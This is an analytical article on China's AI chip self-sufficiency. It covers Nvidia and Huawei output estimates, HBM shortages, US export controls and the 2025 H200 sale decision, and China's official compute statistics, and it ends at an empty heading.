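The rate for 2027 may depend mostly on how many chips Nvidia decides to send to China. Its RTX Pro 5500 workstation card is weak enough to sell there under US rules. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, relays a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards. 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that orders from all Chinese companies passed 6 million, while Nvidia can make at most 3 million next year worldwide because it is likely to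 reserve much of its manufacturing capacity for its newest AI chips. By November the orders were worth $70 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reports that Nvidia would deliver roughly 1% of them over the next few months.

Bernstein expected Chinese suppliers to provide $39 billion of AI chips in 2027. Ignoring all other imports, China's self-sufficiency rate that year would be 98% if Nvidia filled 1% of its $70 billion of Chinese orders, 85% if it filled 10%, and 36% if it filled all of them. Chinese production would be the same in each case. Nvidia will not fill all of them, and many are probably padded, since buyers who expect to receive a small fraction of their orders tend to ask for more. Still, $70 billion is about as much as Bernstein thought China would want to spend on all AI chips in 2027.

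### What counts as China's supply

The published rates leave out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and probably most smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's count of China's compute at the end of 2025, which lists each source separately, shows how much this matters. Chinese suppliers accounted for 904,000 H100e:

| What the total includes | Total (H100e) | Share from Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
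| Chinese chips and legal imports | 1.36 million | 66% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 50% |
| The same plus compute rented abroad | 2.84 million | 32% |

These are shares of all chips acquired over several years, so they are not directly comparable with a rate for 2025 alone. They are also uncertain, and ChinaTalk's wide range for rented compute by itself moves the last figure between 25% and 37%.

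The share also depends on the unit used. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese suppliers had sold about 2.4 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and foreign companies had legally sold China about 2 million. The Chinese share of legal supply is therefore 55% by number of chips and 66% by H100e. Surprisingly, measuring by performance raises the Chinese share, because three-quarters of the imports were H20s, which have a low H100e value. The H20 is good at running models, so the Chinese share would be lower than 66% if measured by performance at that task.

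Rented compute has kept growing. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network. If these are Nvidia B300s, they provide about 340,000 H100e, more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for all the AI chips Chinese suppliers had ever sold. In November The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were rushing to rent more because they feared new American restrictions. Washington announced such restrictions a week later. If they work, Chinese chips' share of all the compute that Chinese companies can use will rise from 32% towards 50%, even if Chinese factories make no extra chips.

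Leaving out rented compute can make sense when estimating how China would cope if it lost all access to foreign chips, because rented compute could disappear suddenly. But a percentage is the wrong measure for that, because China would keep the 1.8 million H100e already in the country, including imported and smuggled chips, and could add whatever its own factories made each year.

### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

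A chip generally counts as Chinese in these rates if a Chinese company designs and sells it, even if the parts came from other countries. The most important example is Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of its logic dies, which Huawei obtained through an intermediary. The 910C accounts for about 499,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese suppliers. Without it, Chinese chips would make up 14% of the compute that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025.

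That 14% is a low estimate, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made some of the 910C's dies. It isn't a strict minimum, though, since some of the other Chinese chips also came from foreign factories. Chan and colleagues favor Iluvatar partly because TSMC legally makes some of its chips, which makes supply more reliable.

Foreign factories are still important in 2026. China Money Network reports that Chinese suppliers will provide about 3.5 million AI chips this year, including around 1 million made overseas, while demand exceeds 5 million. Chinese companies have also bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. These numbers give four different rates:

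| What the rate measures, 2026 | Calculation (millions of chips) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese brands as a share of chips supplied | 3.5 ÷ 4.5 | 78% |
| Chinese brands as a share of demand | 3.5 ÷ 5 | 70% |
| Chips made in China as a share of chips supplied | 2.5 ÷ 4.5 | 56% |
| Chips made in China as a share of demand | 2.5 ÷ 5 | 50% |

A chip made in China may also contain foreign memory. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* names high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chip production as China's largest gaps. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to both, and to CoWoS, as severely constrained. CoWoS is the TSMC packaging process that joins logic dies to HBM. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, by value, according to Epoch AI.

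A chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits production. For example, a country might be able to make enough logic dies for 100 chips a year but enough HBM for only 40. It could sell 100 chips a year while its stock of foreign HBM lasted, and all 100 would count as domestic in its self-sufficiency rate. When the stock ran out, production would fall to 40 a year.

Chipmaking machines are the least visible foreign input. Morgan Stanley's earlier forecast assumed that Chinese factories making chips at 12 nanometres and below, which includes the processes used for AI chips, would go from about 8,000 wafers a month in 2023 to 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030, and that about half of the chips on each wafer would work. That growth requires many more machines, and the United States and its allies restrict sales of the best ones. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency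 dream* (2025) argues that China is unlikely to become fully self-sufficient any time soon because advanced machines and materials are hard to make.

*China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026), published by DIGITIMES, gives a forecast of 66% self-sufficiency in manufacturing advanced-node chips by 2035. This doesn't contradict Morgan Stanley's forecast of 86% for AI chips in 2030, because advanced-node chips also include processors for phones and computers, but it is still far from full self-sufficiency.

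By a strict standard, the United States isn't self-sufficient either. TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies, and South Korean companies supply most of its HBM. But these suppliers are willing and allowed to sell to Nvidia, whereas China has to plan for being cut off. Designing its own chips is still an achievement for China, and it gives Chinese software developers a platform that the US government cannot withdraw.

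### Have the export controls backfired?

Huang thinks the controls gave Nvidia's Chinese business to Huawei. He told the Associated Press that America should protect its national security but also compete and maximise its exports. *Ball game's over* (2026), an essay from the think tank Brookings, goes further and argues that American companies have lost the Chinese market for good. It opposes both extending the controls to other countries to stop Chinese evasion and restricting purchases of Chinese memory chips.

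The controls could speed up substitution in a few ways. When Chinese cloud companies cannot buy the best Nvidia chips, they buy from Huawei or Cambricon, which then have more money to spend on better chips. Developers adapt their software to Chinese chips, which makes the next purchase easier. Investors become more willing to pay for new factories because they expect foreign competition to stay away. Bernstein wrote in an earlier report that the controls had given Chinese vendors a "unique opportunity", as they did not have to compete with the best foreign chips. Oxford Economics agrees that the controls strengthened China's resolve to build its own supply chain.

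Others could reply that the rate is high mostly because Chinese companies can't get enough Nvidia chips, which was the purpose of the export controls. The Brookings essay is weaker on this point. It says American companies have "exactly zero" of the Chinese AI chip market, but Chinese companies have since bought more than a million Nvidia chips in 2026. It also describes Chinese use of rented American chips as marginal, but ChinaTalk estimated that these provided more compute than all the Chinese chips sold by the end of 2025.

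Beijing has also pushed the rate up directly. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel their orders for an earlier Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The regulator justified this by saying that Chinese chips had become as good as the versions Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans its biggest tech companies from acquiring Nvidia chips, says report*. The government subsidises electricity for data centres that use less efficient Chinese chips, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reports direct pressure on AI companies to use more local chips.

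It is unclear how much the controls contributed to Beijing's orders. The Brookings essay argues that they were at least part of the cause, because Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, banned it, then allowed it again, and Chinese officials concluded that American suppliers were unreliable. But the essay also compares chips with payment cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for many years while its own network, UnionPay, caught up, although no American export control had forced it to. This suggests that Beijing might have protected its chipmakers anyway, once they were good enough.

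During a chip shortage, Chinese suppliers can sell nearly everything they make, so an extra Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's compute and takes little business from Huawei. Bernstein's *China AI* (2025) forecast that both foreign and Chinese vendors would be short of supply throughout 2025. Bernstein later forecast that the shortage would last through 2027, with supply and demand in balance from 2028. An imported chip would then be more likely to take a sale from a Chinese company. Huang's argument that exports would slow China's chip industry should therefore be stronger for 2028 than for 2026, although companies choose their software and plan their factories years ahead.

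His argument also applies only to controls on finished chips. Controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they limit how many chips Huawei and its rivals can produce, however many customers they have. Someone could consistently oppose chip controls and support machine controls. Allowing chip sales would lower China's self-sufficiency rate but increase its total compute, while tighter machine controls would probably reduce both.

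If both governments let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's better chips and the companies still chose Huawei's, that would be the best evidence that the high self-sufficiency rate reflects real competitiveness. For now the evidence is mixed. Six million orders for a weakened workstation card suggest strong unmet demand for Nvidia, and the price of the discontinued RTX Pro 6000D has doubled in China. Chan and colleagues found that Nvidia chips became harder to get after the Supermicro smuggling case, and that buyers turned to Chinese chips as a result. But Chinese companies were reluctant to buy the 6000D at launch because they thought it too expensive for its performance. The AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu told Morgan Stanley that they would use Chinese chips if the cost of running models on them was competitive.

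Chan and colleagues estimate that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and Cambricon's MLU690 run DeepSeek's R1 model 50 to 150% faster than Nvidia's H20. But none of the Chinese chips they compared reaches much more than a third of the speed of Nvidia's H200.

Training is a harder test than inference, and Nvidia still dominates it, according to Li. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and others have started training models on large numbers of linked Nvidia desktop chips. They would hardly go to that trouble if good Chinese training chips were plentiful. If several leading developers switched to Chinese chips for their largest training runs without pressure from Beijing, that would be much better evidence for Huang's view than any market share.

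Total compute is another useful check, because the controls were meant to limit how much compute China could use, whoever made the chips. One year's figures wouldn't show whether the controls had backfired, since they could slow China down now and still help its chipmakers in the long run. The clearest sign of backfiring would be China's total compute growing faster than America's for several years, using logic dies and memory made in Chinese factories.

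## Counting Huawei's chips: the 2025 decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China

How much export controls hold China back depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make, and in 2025 the US government gave two very different estimates. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department said in June that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. By December, officials reportedly thought that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" of a single model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. This suggested that the controls were failing, whereas the June figure had suggested they were working. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there.

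### Why the White House approved the H200

Most of what outsiders know about the officials' reasoning comes from a Bloomberg report, which John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, quoted in a letter questioning the decision. According to the report, White House officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. They also considered the estimate that Huawei could soon make millions of 910Cs.

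If both judgements were right, there was a good case for selling. A ban reduces China's compute only if Chinese companies can't replace the missing chips. If Huawei could supply millions of chips in systems as good as Nvidia's, a ban would barely reduce China's compute, while Nvidia would lose a lot of sales and Huawei would be protected from competition at home. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its own market, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Nvidia similarly warned that blocking its sales had sped up China's own chipmaking and created new global rivals, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors*.

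The approval did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the US government was to take 25% of H200 sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licence applications case by case, under security conditions. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), gives strengthening national security as the aim of the sales.

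### What happened to the sales

Sacks had doubts within days, saying on 12 December that China had worked out what the Americans were trying to do and was "rejecting our chips". In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

American licences were not the main obstacle. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent was allowed 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. A House committee published these numbers only in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export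 controls at Commerce, still described exports as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Beijing was the bigger obstacle. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should run their models on Chinese chips where possible. Total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company had to keep most of the chips covered by its American licence outside mainland China. A week later Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

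Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't explain why. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

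Nvidia's revenue seems too low for the reported 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion represents only 80,000 to 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would have brought in at least $15 billion. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler said in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had reached either mainland China or Hong Kong. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the stockpile, or many of the chips came by other routes. The two anonymous sources behind the number may also have been wrong.

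The sales are therefore weak evidence of whether the H200 would have hurt Huawei, since so few reached Chinese data centres. They do suggest that China's government is willing to give up some compute now to protect its own chipmakers. In 2025 McGuire thought China's refusal of an earlier Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and SemiAnalysis expected Beijing to change its mind as soon as Huawei ran short of memory. But Beijing was still holding back H200s in November 2026, when a server with eight of them cost three times as much on the unofficial market as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

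### CloudMatrix 384 against NVL72

Officials were right that Huawei's system can match Nvidia's on some measures. It does so by using far more hardware:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 (first Blackwell version) | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP16 performance | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Stacks of HBM | 3,072 | 576 | 5.3 |
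| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW | 3.9 |

SemiAnalysis estimated the power figures in April 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported them. By those estimates, Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

The CloudMatrix's performance lead also depends on the precision. Blackwell chips do twice as many operations per second at FP8 as at FP16, so the NVL72 reaches about 360 PFLOPS at FP8. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so the CloudMatrix stays at 300 PFLOPS, and Nvidia's 72 chips are faster than Huawei's 384 for a developer who works in FP8.

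The extra electricity is probably Huawei's smallest problem. Moolenaar's letter quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints." Memory is the more serious problem, because one CloudMatrix uses as much HBM as five NVL72s, and HBM is the part China finds hardest to make.

The comparison is also between single systems, so it doesn't account for how many each company can build. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made far more chips than most analysts expected, it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of its larger successors by 2027. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks of 72 chips over the same period.

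A system comparison can still help a Chinese AI lab judge whether Huawei could sell it a good machine, and on paper it seems that Huawei could. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive. Every chip in a CloudMatrix can send data to the other 383 at 400 gigabytes a second, even when all of them are sending at once. That is less than half the speed inside Nvidia's rack, but the fast network connects five times as many chips. To judge whether export controls were limiting China's total compute, though, the officials needed to know how many such systems Huawei could make.

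### Logic dies and finished chips

A count of Huawei's chips can go wrong because a finished 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, and Huawei is much shorter of HBM than of dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study, that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. They also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for another million 910Cs and nearly half a million older 910Bs.

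The HBM came almost entirely from abroad. SemiAnalysis estimated that China bought 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in a single month, after Washington announced controls on HBM in December 2024 but before it began to enforce them. Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, but other Chinese chipmakers also needed some of the stacks.

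SemiAnalysis then estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its logic dies. With only Chinese HBM, it could make 250,000 to 300,000, because CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, would produce only about 2 million stacks that year. Those stacks would be enough for about 650 CloudMatrix systems.

This could explain the officials' figure of a "few million", which Bloomberg described as an estimate of Huawei's production *capacity*. The figure was a reasonable, perhaps even low, estimate of how many chips Chinese factories could make logic dies for, but a poor forecast of finished 910Cs.

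### Three forecasts of Huawei's output

Three outside analyses forecast how many chips Huawei would make, each with different assumptions:

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) | | |
| White House officials, December 2025 | | "a few million" 910Cs | Capacity rather than output |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Continued growth from the high end of published estimates |
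| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | Twice the median case |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Chinese HBM only, no smuggling |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled HBM, plus slower memory |

The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was probably about a quarter of the true number. SemiAnalysis called it "significantly off the mark" as early as September 2025. Most of the chips Huawei made that year depended on its stocks of TSMC dies and Korean memory, so an estimate based on what Chinese factories could make from start to finish would have been much lower. The Commerce Department may have made its estimate that way, but outsiders can't easily tell.

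McGuire's analysis cites SemiAnalysis as expecting Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. That range is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026; its estimate for 2025 was 805,000. McGuire therefore presented 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, "double the highest public estimates", when it should have been his median case for 2025, because SemiAnalysis had published nearly the same number three months earlier.

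His main conclusion still holds despite the mistake. In the high case, Huawei's compute output is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it falls from under 3% to 1%. The share falls even though Huawei's production at least doubles each year, because Nvidia is making more chips and replacing them with much faster ones.

If 800,000 910Cs equal 5% of the compute Nvidia produced in 2025, the Commerce Department's count of 200,000 equals a little over 1%. Nvidia therefore produced about 20 times as much compute as Huawei, while the official count implied about 80 times. An error of a factor of four is a serious failure for a government that bases policy on such counts, but Nvidia's lead was still enormous.

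For 2026 SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree by a factor of five or more, mostly because they counted different sources of memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends consists of:

- 750,000 950PRs, which use a slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in large amounts
- 430,000 910Cs, using what is left of the foreign HBM stockpile and HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
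- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. The rest of the difference comes from Huawei's workarounds. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for advanced language models. Huawei avoided part of that problem by designing the 950PR for prefill, which depends less on memory speed. Forecasts of Huawei's output should probably allow for more such workarounds.

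Epoch AI's median estimate matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis also agree about 2025, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's memory data. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, though smuggling accounts for a fairly small part of the total.

### From a quarter of the chips to 4% of the compute

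Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, so Huawei's 1.5 million would be about a quarter as many. The gap in computing power is much larger, because the average Ascend is equivalent to 0.59 H100s and the average Nvidia chip to 3.9. Huawei's output therefore comes to 0.88 million H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

H100-equivalent (H100e) figures don't account for memory or software, and both probably make Huawei's position in 2026 worse than these figures indicate. Half of its chips have slow memory, and its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

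If the White House officials had been right and Huawei made 3 million 910Cs in 2026, that would be about 2.4 million H100 equivalents, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's output. China would still be far behind, but Huawei could meet much more of Chinese companies' demand. The argument that a ban was pointless depended on how much of that demand Huawei could meet.

The H200 licences approved by May were worth roughly 880,000 H100e, counting each H200 as one H100e. That is under 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, so supporters of the sales could fairly say that they posed little threat to America's lead. But it is also about as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell would have been nearly four times Huawei's expected output. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself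 in any year before 2028 or 2029.

White House officials approved the sales partly because they thought China could make enough good chips anyway. The strongest objection to this reasoning is that, if Huawei's output is as small as Epoch AI estimates, H200s would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's chips. Someone could still support the sales for other reasons, such as the revenue or keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, but would have to accept that the sales help China's AI companies considerably.

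### The claim that China makes 60% of mainstream chips

Huang said on a podcast that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, which is a much broader count. The number is hard to check because "mainstream" has no standard definition, but the term usually covers chips made with older processes. Huang argued that China has plenty of chipmaking capacity, so export controls can't deny it compute.

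Older processes are a bad way to make AI chips because they fit far fewer transistors into the same area. A common 28-nanometre process fits about 30 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a 28-nanometre version would need about 2,700 square millimetres of logic, more than three times the area of the largest die a factory can make. It would also use much more electricity and still need the same HBM.

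China's mainstream chip industry does help it indirectly, by training engineers and using some machines that can also make more advanced chips. According to SemiAnalysis, China can still buy, for some factories, a type of lithography machine (which prints circuits onto silicon) that is good enough to make 7-nanometre chips, the class Huawei uses. But this mostly helps China make logic dies, and Huawei already has more of those than it can use.

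### What could close the gap

Larger systems could help Huawei get more out of its chips. Its next system links 8,192 chips and could suit models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, only a few of which work on each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The messages between chips are also tiny in this kind of work (Huawei says 96% are two bytes long), so the slower links matter less. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that outsiders would need to check how well this works. Larger systems also don't increase the number of chips Huawei makes. Even if Huawei got twice as much useful work as Nvidia out of each unit of peak performance, the chips it makes in 2026 would do less than 8% as much useful work as Nvidia's.

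Better yields (the share of dies on each wafer that work) would help too. A single defect can ruin a die, so yields fall quickly as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. The higher yield of smaller dies is probably why Huawei's newer chip is less powerful on paper than the 910C. McGuire took that drop in power as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. But better logic-die yields won't raise Huawei's output much while HBM is scarce.

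Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei's output to start shifting from HBM towards chip performance by 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese supply would shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times, while its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3 times to 9 times. Better logic yields would then matter more, because Huawei could put more or larger logic dies into each chip.

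Chinese-made HBM matters most for now. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. If it also smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

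The gap could narrow further by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, with China using 600,000 wafers a month for HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That would be 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia will probably make more by 2030. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies in its AI chips from 2030 to make up for its older manufacturing process.

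These forecasts depend heavily on a Chinese memory industry that is only starting to make HBM, so they could be badly wrong. Huawei's output in 2027 should be a good test, because Epoch AI expects the foreign HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei makes well over a million Ascends in 2027, mostly with fast Chinese memory, China's HBM production is growing much faster than these analysts expected, and the case that the controls limit Huawei's output would be weaker.

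## China's official exaflops figure

China's government publishes its own count of the country's AI computing power, which it calls "intelligent computing". On 21 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the total at 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The South China Morning Post then reported that China might have a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than people thought. The Star ran the same article under the headline *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*.

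The article reached 6,000 by dividing the ministry's total by the combined speed of China's machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Their combined speed must have been about 0.3 exaflops. But the ministry counts theoretical peak speed at FP16, as CGTN (2026) confirms for the March total, while the TOP500 measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of equations at FP64. The list also covers only machines whose owners submit results, and Jack Dongarra, who co-founded it, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced ones. The article concedes, a few lines below the headline, that the two numbers are not directly comparable.

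An H100 does 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, so 1,882 EFLOPS is about 1.9 million H100e. That is close to the independent estimate of about 1.8 million H100e in mainland China at the end of 2025. The official figure for that date was 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1.6 million H100e, so the government's count was slightly lower than the outside one. (Six thousand times the outside estimate would be about 11 billion H100s, over 500 times as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide.)

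The close match may be partly luck. ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from under 200,000 to over 1.3 million H100e, and it is unclear whether Chinese officials count smuggled chips at all. Without them, ChinaTalk's total estimate falls to about 1.4 million H100e. The official total is still plausible whether or not it includes smuggled chips.

The article also estimated that the ministry's figure equals 120 to 230 exaflops at FP64, the precision the TOP500 uses. The high end is right if China's chips are only 8 times faster at FP16 than at FP64. If they are like the H100, which is about 15 times faster, the result is 127 exaflops. The older A100s that China bought before the export controls are 16 times faster, which would give about 118 exaflops. The true number is therefore probably near the bottom of the article's range.

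Differences in precision explain a factor of about 15, which leaves a gap of about 400 times between China's AI data centres and its listed supercomputers. That gap exists mostly because companies rarely enter AI data centres in the TOP500, in China or anywhere else. The same method would give the United States a dark pool too. Its roughly 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 provided about 14,000 EFLOPS at FP16, 3,000 times the combined speed of its four fastest listed machines.

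### The official series and the 2030 target

The official figures since early 2025 look like this:

| Date | EFLOPS | H100e at FP16 | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 0.8 million | Ministry |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million | Ministry |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | Ministry and National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million | Ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | Ministry |
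| June 2026 | 2,400 | 2.4 million | Institute for data development |
| July 2026 | about 2,450 | 2.5 million | National Data Administration |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.9 million | Ministry |

Older figures do not fit this series. At the end of 2024, the ministry counted 90 EFLOPS of AI computing power out of 280 EFLOPS of all kinds, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). Three months later, its AI figure was 748 EFLOPS. If both AI figures used FP16, China would have added about 665,000 H100e in one quarter, more than all the foreign AI chips it had legally imported by the end of 2025, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

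The ministry almost certainly changed its method, and the older figure probably used FP32. An H100 is either twice or 15 times as fast at FP16 as at FP32, depending on which of its arithmetic units one counts, so a change of precision could plausibly produce an eightfold jump. Gu (2025) reported in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* that the ministry's figure for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS. An earlier article by Gu reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI compute at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, which is eight times the ministry's figure for that year but fits its 2025 figures well.

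Joining the two series greatly overstates growth. A rise from 90 to 1,590 EFLOPS would mean that China's AI compute grew nearly 18-fold in 2025, but it slightly more than doubled from IDC's figure of 725 EFLOPS.

There may be a smaller break in the second half of 2025. The total rose by only 40 EFLOPS between March and June, then by about 800 in the next six months, equivalent to roughly 810,000 H100e. Huawei's entire output for 2025 was about 800,000 chips, or 640,000 H100e, and its smaller Chinese rivals and smugglers probably could not have supplied the rest in half a year. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an IDC forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, a third below the official result. Officials may have found data centres they had missed before, or owners may have switched on chips they had bought earlier.

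China's totals can also mislead because two government bodies publish them. They agreed on 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. For June 2026, however, the ministry gave 2,185, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* puts the ministry's June figure next to the data administration's July figure of about 2,450, which makes it look as if China added 12% in a month. Compared with the June figure of 2,400, the increase was about 2%.

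The target of 9,800 EFLOPS comes from the ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030, which the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) summarises. The plan doesn't state the numerical precision, but its starting point of 1,590 EFLOPS matches the FP16 series, so the target presumably uses FP16 too, which would make it about 9.9 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026 alone, more than twice the total China aims to have in 2030.

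People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) quotes Guo Liang, an engineer at a government research academy, calling the growth targets ambitious. But China's total grew 177% in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua (2026), and reaching the target takes only about 40% a year after that. If the total doubled each year, it would pass the 9,800 target in late summer 2028. Chinese planners may prefer targets they expect to beat. Their earlier goal for all computing power was 300 EFLOPS by 2025, and China had already reached 280 by the end of 2024. They may also doubt that China's chipmakers can keep up the recent pace. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei alone would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, more in one year than the whole country's target.

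### LineShine

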